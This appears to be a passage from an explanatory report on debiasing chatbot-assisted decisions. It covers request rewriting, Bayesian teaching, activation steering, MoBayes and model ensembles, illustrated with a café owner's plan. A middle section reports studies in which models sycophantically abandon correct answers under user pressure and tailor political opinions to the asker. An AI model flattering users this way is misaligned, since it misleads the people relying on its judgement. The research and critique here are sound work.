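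People could like a facilitator even if it did not have the effect they thought it had. In the charity trial, 90 of the people who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 of those who preferred the questioning one said that it made the discussion more inclusive. In the transcripts, however, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and members wrote slightly fewer messages when Gemini was present. People may feel that they have a say when a facilitator thanks them and summarises their views. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator got more members to contribute, perhaps because it often called on them by name. Their participants rated GPT-4o as better than a human facilitator at drawing out and summarising information, but also as more distracting.

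Presenting several views at once may provoke less distrust than arguing against the user. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which news chatbots designed to give balanced viewpoints could win the trust of people with different ideologies, including strong believers in conspiracy theories. Readers may trust a balanced answer because it contains something they agree with. But they could still read only the parts they like, so a trial would need to check what they believe or decide afterwards.

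### Whether the benefits last

None of these trials shows a lasting benefit. Alsobay and colleagues gave their groups ten minutes to talk, and Parisi and colleagues gave theirs five minutes per round. Hall and Hart's participants had a single conversation. The longest group session, with the seniors and juniors, lasted less than two hours.

Repeated use could make a challenging chatbot more useful. After a few months, the café owner might begin to raise the obvious objections herself and use the chatbot only to find any she had missed. She might also learn which of its objections tend to be right. But she could just as easily learn to skim past its objections, as some participants in Chiang and colleagues' study did within eight cases, once the advocate began repeating itself. People may also tire of an AI facilitator they enjoyed at first. Parisi and colleagues warn that novelty may explain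 some of the preference for theirs.

People who know that a chatbot will look for problems may stop looking for them themselves, and their first drafts may get worse even while their final decisions improve. A single session can't reveal this. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to use either a challenging chatbot or an ordinary one for several months, then compare the decisions the two groups make without a chatbot. The decisions would have to be ones that can be checked against outcomes, such as sales forecasts or estimates of when a project will finish.

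## Ways to reduce the imported bias

Nobody has run trials that long, but researchers have tested several ways to make models less biased. Some change the request, some change the model, and others move part of the task to a separate program. The café owner can change her own requests, but the other remedies are mostly for developers.

### Rewriting the request

Turning an opinion into a question removes one source of bias, but a request can contain several. In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models look for the other biases themselves. The model splits the request into sentences and checks each one for bias. If it finds any, it identifies the kind and rewrites the request. It repeats this process until it finds no more bias, then answers.

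The researchers tested this on questions about finance, medicine and law with two possible answers. They added up to three sentences favouring the wrong answer. One said that most people chose it, one said that it was correct for 70% of the questions, and one threatened severe punishment for wrongly choosing the other answer. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with all three sentences present.

| | Finance | Medicine | Law |
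|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 19% | 0% | 9% |
| Warning about bias | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| One rewrite, without analysis | 88% | 77% | 85% |
| Full procedure | 96% | 88% | 94% |

For GPT-4o, a single rewrite achieved most of the gain. The full procedure raised the weaker GPT-3.5's accuracy on the legal questions from 22% to 78%, but a single rewrite lowered it to 12%. The full procedure requires several extra requests to the model for each answer. All four models tested are now old, and newer ones may improve less.

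Every request in these comparisons contained a sentence that should have been removed, so the results don't show how often the procedure removes something useful. The statement "70% of the questions have answer B" was misleading in the experiment, but it is a base rate, and a good reasoner would have used it if it had been true. A model that deletes such sentences might also delete "half of the cafés in this town close within five years", so the café owner should ask to see the rewritten request before the model answers it.

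### Changing the model

Developers can train a model to give accurate probabilities, as Igoe and colleagues did, or to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) describes the second method, "Bayesian teaching", with personalised recommendations as the example. The model has to work out what a user cares about from her choices. Without special training, models often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

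*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) found that, without extra training, models' recommendations stopped improving after one interaction with a user. Training the models on a Bayesian program's interactions improved their recommendations, and the skill carried over to new subjects. According to Google Research, this worked better than training them on a program that knew the user's preferences from the start, even though the Bayesian program made mistakes early on.

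This is probably because the program's guesses follow from evidence the model can also see. Suppose a traveller picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest. A teacher that already knows the traveller's preferences might recommend short flights from then on, which trains the model to draw a conclusion that one choice can't support. The Bayesian program gives weight to both explanations until another choice favours one of them.

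The method needs a task for which a program can calculate the right update, and no such program exists for a particular café's prospects. Learning what a user wants is also different from learning whether her plan will work, and a model that improved only at learning what she wants could become better at flattering her.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) introduces MoLaCE, a method that changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. Kim and Torr started with pairs of requests that differed only in slant, such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful to humans in small doses?" and the same question with "challenges" in place of "supports". The average difference in internal activity between the two versions gave them a rough measure of slant, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity to push an answer either way.

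No single strength of push worked for every question, so MoLaCE averages the next-word probabilities from several strengths in both directions, with weights that depend on how the request is slanted. Kim and Torr tested it on three small open models and counted how often a model correctly answered all three wordings of a question: the original and two with opposite slants.

| | Common misconceptions: before | Common misconceptions: with MoLaCE | School and professional subjects: before | School and professional subjects: with MoLaCE |
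|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 21% | 23% | 34% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 59% | 43% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 23% | 59% | 50% |

The last row shows that the method can do harm. Accuracy usually rose on the original wordings too, for example from 64% to 74% for Mistral on misconceptions. Either those wordings were also slanted, or part of the gain came from something other than removing slant. MoLaCE requires access to the model's internal activity and extra computation for every word, so someone using an ordinary chatbot can't apply it.

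### A critic that is firm but correctable

Making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at accepting corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) concluded this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* after testing why models give up right answers. In-context updating means changing an answer because of information in the conversation, which is often what a user wants.

Researchers gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They added a sentence backing a plausible wrong answer and varied who had supposedly said it. The user's opinion influenced the models more than a friend's or stranger's, but much less than an expert's or a textbook's, which suggests that sycophancy is not mainly about pleasing the user. The more reliable a source was said to be, the more often the models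 followed it. When the user backed one wrong answer and a more trustworthy source backed another, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

In another experiment, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's mistake shifted the answers about as much as when the user would see them. The researchers checked that the models understood the difference by using a side task in which the best choice depended on who would read the reply. Sycophancy about facts therefore seems to come largely from giving an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence. Political opinions may be different, since Törnberg and Schimmel found signs that models adapt them to the person asking.

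Shapira and colleagues tested whether models that agree less with users also accept good evidence less often, as they should if both are parts of the same habit. They added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted that answer 78% of the time when the suggestion came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as reliable. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%.

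Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but neither model distinguished well between the reliable source and the user. Each was only about 1.3 times as likely to follow the source as the user. Similarly, telling models not to be sycophantic made them less willing to follow reliable sources too, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

Some of Opus 5's stubbornness may be reasonable. In most of these tests, the "textbook" was just a sentence in the request about what a textbook stated, which a user could make up. Asking to see the page would be sensible, but the tests allowed only the letter of an answer as a reply.

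The researchers also looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely a sycophantic answer would become if they set that weight to zero:

effect of removing w ≈ −w × (change in loss per unit change in w).

The loss is higher when the model gives an answer a lower probability, so a large positive result means the weight supports sycophancy. The researchers averaged the results over 512 sycophantic answers, protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest averages to zero, about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

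On new questions, Llama's rate of giving in to the user fell from 57% to 38%, and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even though the examples used to choose the weights included no such sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported.

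| | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backs a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Reliable source backs a wrong answer | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Reliable source backs the right answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

In Llama, good corrections lost 53% of their influence, while the user's mistakes lost only 35%. In Qwen, good corrections lost 25% and mistakes lost 42%. The side effect therefore occurs in both models, but its size relative to the benefit differs a lot between them.

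When the researchers chose weights again using only answers that followed reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated that selection with different examples. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights but not all, so training might be able to separate them. Shapira and colleagues say nobody has done this yet.

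Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise of users' work or approval of their conduct. A chatbot that sticks to its answer on the café owner's rent figures may still overpraise her menu. Instructions against sycophancy also had harmful side effects. One that worked well on Llama lowered the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 62% to 37%.

A test of a critic should therefore include good corrections as well as bad ones. Suppose the critic finds fault with the café owner's lease and she objects. It should keep its position if she only says she disagrees, and change it if she pastes in the clause that proves her right. She can try both, in separate chats, on an old plan whose facts she knows. The critic fails the test if it gives in both times, which is sycophantic, or if it never gives in, which makes it useless to someone with better information.

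### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Another option is to stop asking the language model for probabilities. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical system in which a table lists how common each disease is and how often it causes each symptom. A separate program applies Bayes' rule to the table and chooses the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. The language model then asks the patient that question in ordinary words.

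The model then converts the reply into a value and one of five levels of confidence, so "I think I had a fever" counts for less than a definite yes. The program names a disease once its probability passes a chosen threshold, and gives no diagnosis if it runs out of questions first. A higher threshold produces fewer but more reliable diagnoses.

On 50 simulated patients, MoBayes with the small model GPT-5.4 nano ranked the right disease first 78% of the time and cost 1.4 cents per patient. The much larger GPT-5.4, used alone, did so 60% of the time and cost 19.6 cents per patient.

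| | MoBayes with GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Common diseases (20 patients) | 90% | 55% |
| Moderately common diseases (17 patients) | 71% | 71% |
| Rare diseases (13 patients) | 69% | 54% |

In these figures, GPT-5.4 did about as well on rare diseases as on common ones, while MoBayes did worse on rare ones. They don't support Kesmen and colleagues' claim that MoBayes is almost equally good at all levels of rarity while GPT-5.4 gets sharply worse on rare diseases. The difference on rare diseases is also only nine patients against seven.

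MoBayes had an advantage in this first test because its table came from a million records in the same artificial collection as the patients. In a second test, GPT-5.4 filled in the table from its own knowledge and also generated the patients. MoBayes with the small model got 70% right, GPT-5.4 alone 72%, and the small model alone 52%. Separating the jobs let a cheap model nearly match an expensive one, but much of MoBayes's lead in the first test probably came from the better numbers in its table.

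In this second test, the researchers compared the two systems separately on rare and common diseases, using a score that combines accuracy with willingness to give a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 alone scored higher than MoBayes on common diseases (95 against 83), but MoBayes scored higher on rare ones (84 against 75). A parallel test with Gemini 3.1 showed the same pattern, though the gap on rare diseases was only three points.

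Base rates had little effect on MoBayes's overall accuracy, which stayed at 70% in a separate run that replaced the real disease frequencies with equal ones. In that run, it got more rare diseases right and fewer moderately common ones. The program asks at least 12 questions, and the answers can outweigh a prior. The most common disease was about 200 times as frequent as the rarest, but five independent answers that each favour the rarer disease by 3 to 1 multiply its odds by 243. The café owner has far fewer independent facts, so her base rate matters more.

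The system has drawbacks besides the price of the model. Someone has to build the table, the program can't diagnose a disease that isn't in it, and it ignores anything a patient mentions beyond the question asked. For a café, a spreadsheet with a base rate and a few likelihood ratios does the same job on a small scale.

### Why several models are not several advisers

The owner could also ask five chatbots for an estimate and average the answers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each has a typical error of e, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, the average of n models has a typical error of

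e × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

If five models are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to 9 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it only to 16.5 points, and adding more models would not bring it below 15.5.

Models from different companies give similar estimates. Kesmen and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 gave for 45 symptoms in each of 18 diseases, and found a correlation of 0.93. This correlation is between the models' estimates, not their errors, so it could be high because both models are accurate. But chatbots also agree about existential risk from AI, where there is no record to check their estimates against, so some of their agreement probably comes from similar training.

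The two models' lists of symptoms overlapped much less. GPT-5.4 proposed 160 symptoms and Gemini 89, and only those 45 appeared under the same name in both lists. Some of the others must have been the same symptom in different words. Even so, a second chatbot may be more useful for suggesting what else to check than for confirming a number.

Debate doesn't remove a bias that the models share. Kim and Torr had four copies of a model discuss each question for two rounds and then vote. On questions about common misconceptions, the share that Mistral answered correctly in all three wordings fell from 30% to 12%, and Phi's share fell from 21% to almost zero. But debate helped on a set of yes-or-no questions, where Mistral's accuracy on the original wordings rose from 62% to 73%. In Lyu and colleagues' tests with planted hints, debate lowered average accuracy in nine of twelve combinations of model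 and subject, though sometimes only slightly.

These debates were between copies of one model, and a mixed panel should do better. The formula suggests looking for advisers whose errors have different causes. For the café owner, a chatbot, the council's records and someone who has run a café nearby would probably make a better panel than three chatbots.

### A worked session

The owner who is 80% sure of success can combine several of these remedies, as in the session below. Nobody has tested the session as a whole, and its survival rates and likelihood ratios are assumptions for illustration only.

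She first defines "succeed" as still trading after five years. She then asks in a new chat, without mentioning her plan or her 80%, "What share of new independent cafés in this region are still trading after five years?" The experiments by Dubois and colleagues support asking a neutral question, although they measured sycophancy rather than accuracy.

Before giving any details, she asks for the same rate among owners with catering experience. For both rates she wants the number of cafés, the dates and a link, which she opens. Suppose the records show that 200 of 400 cafés survived, and that 26 of 40 cafés with experienced owners did. Tests in which chatbots misreported official figures support checking the source. The recommendation to use two reference classes is an inference, because prompts that asked models to do this did not reliably improve forecasts.

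She does the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Her main evidence is her experience and a successful trial with a market stall. She judges that such experience is 1.5 times as common among owners whose cafés survive as among those whose cafés close, and that a trial this good is 1.6 times as common.

| | All new cafés | Experienced owners |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 50% | 65% |
| Prior odds | 1.00 | 1.86 |
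| Her experience | × 1.5 | already counted |
| Market stall | × 1.6 | × 1.6 |
| Posterior odds | 2.40 | 2.97 |
| Chance of survival | 71% | 75% |

If she had counted her experience again in the second column, she would have got 82% and thought the records confirmed her original estimate. MoBayes gives some experimental support for doing the calculation separately, but only with simulated patients. The likelihood ratios are her own judgement, and she can't use a spreadsheet to check whether they are right.

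Next she opens two fresh chats and gives each the same facts about her plan, including the rent and the lease. She asks one for the strongest honest case that the café will still be trading in five years, and the other for the strongest honest case that it won't. She limits each case to three points and asks how she can check them. Experiments have shown that one-sided facts sway people and that models sometimes argue one side better, but it is still an inference that reading two separate cases leads to a better decision.

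Suppose the case against her includes the claim that the landlord can raise the rent by a third after two years. She reads the lease and finds the clause. Her rent is £3,000 of her £9,000 monthly costs, so the increase would raise the number of customers she needs each day from 120 to 133. She judges that a problem like this is two thirds as common among cafés that survive as among those that close, which lowers her estimates to 62% and 66%. She lowers them less than she would have if she had come across the clause by chance, because the chatbot was looking for bad news.

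Checking facts like this has good experimental support, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that making models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. If the lease had contained no such clause, she would have dropped the objection and kept her estimates of 71% and 75%. She could then have pasted the real terms into the chat to see whether the chatbot withdrew that objection but kept the other two.
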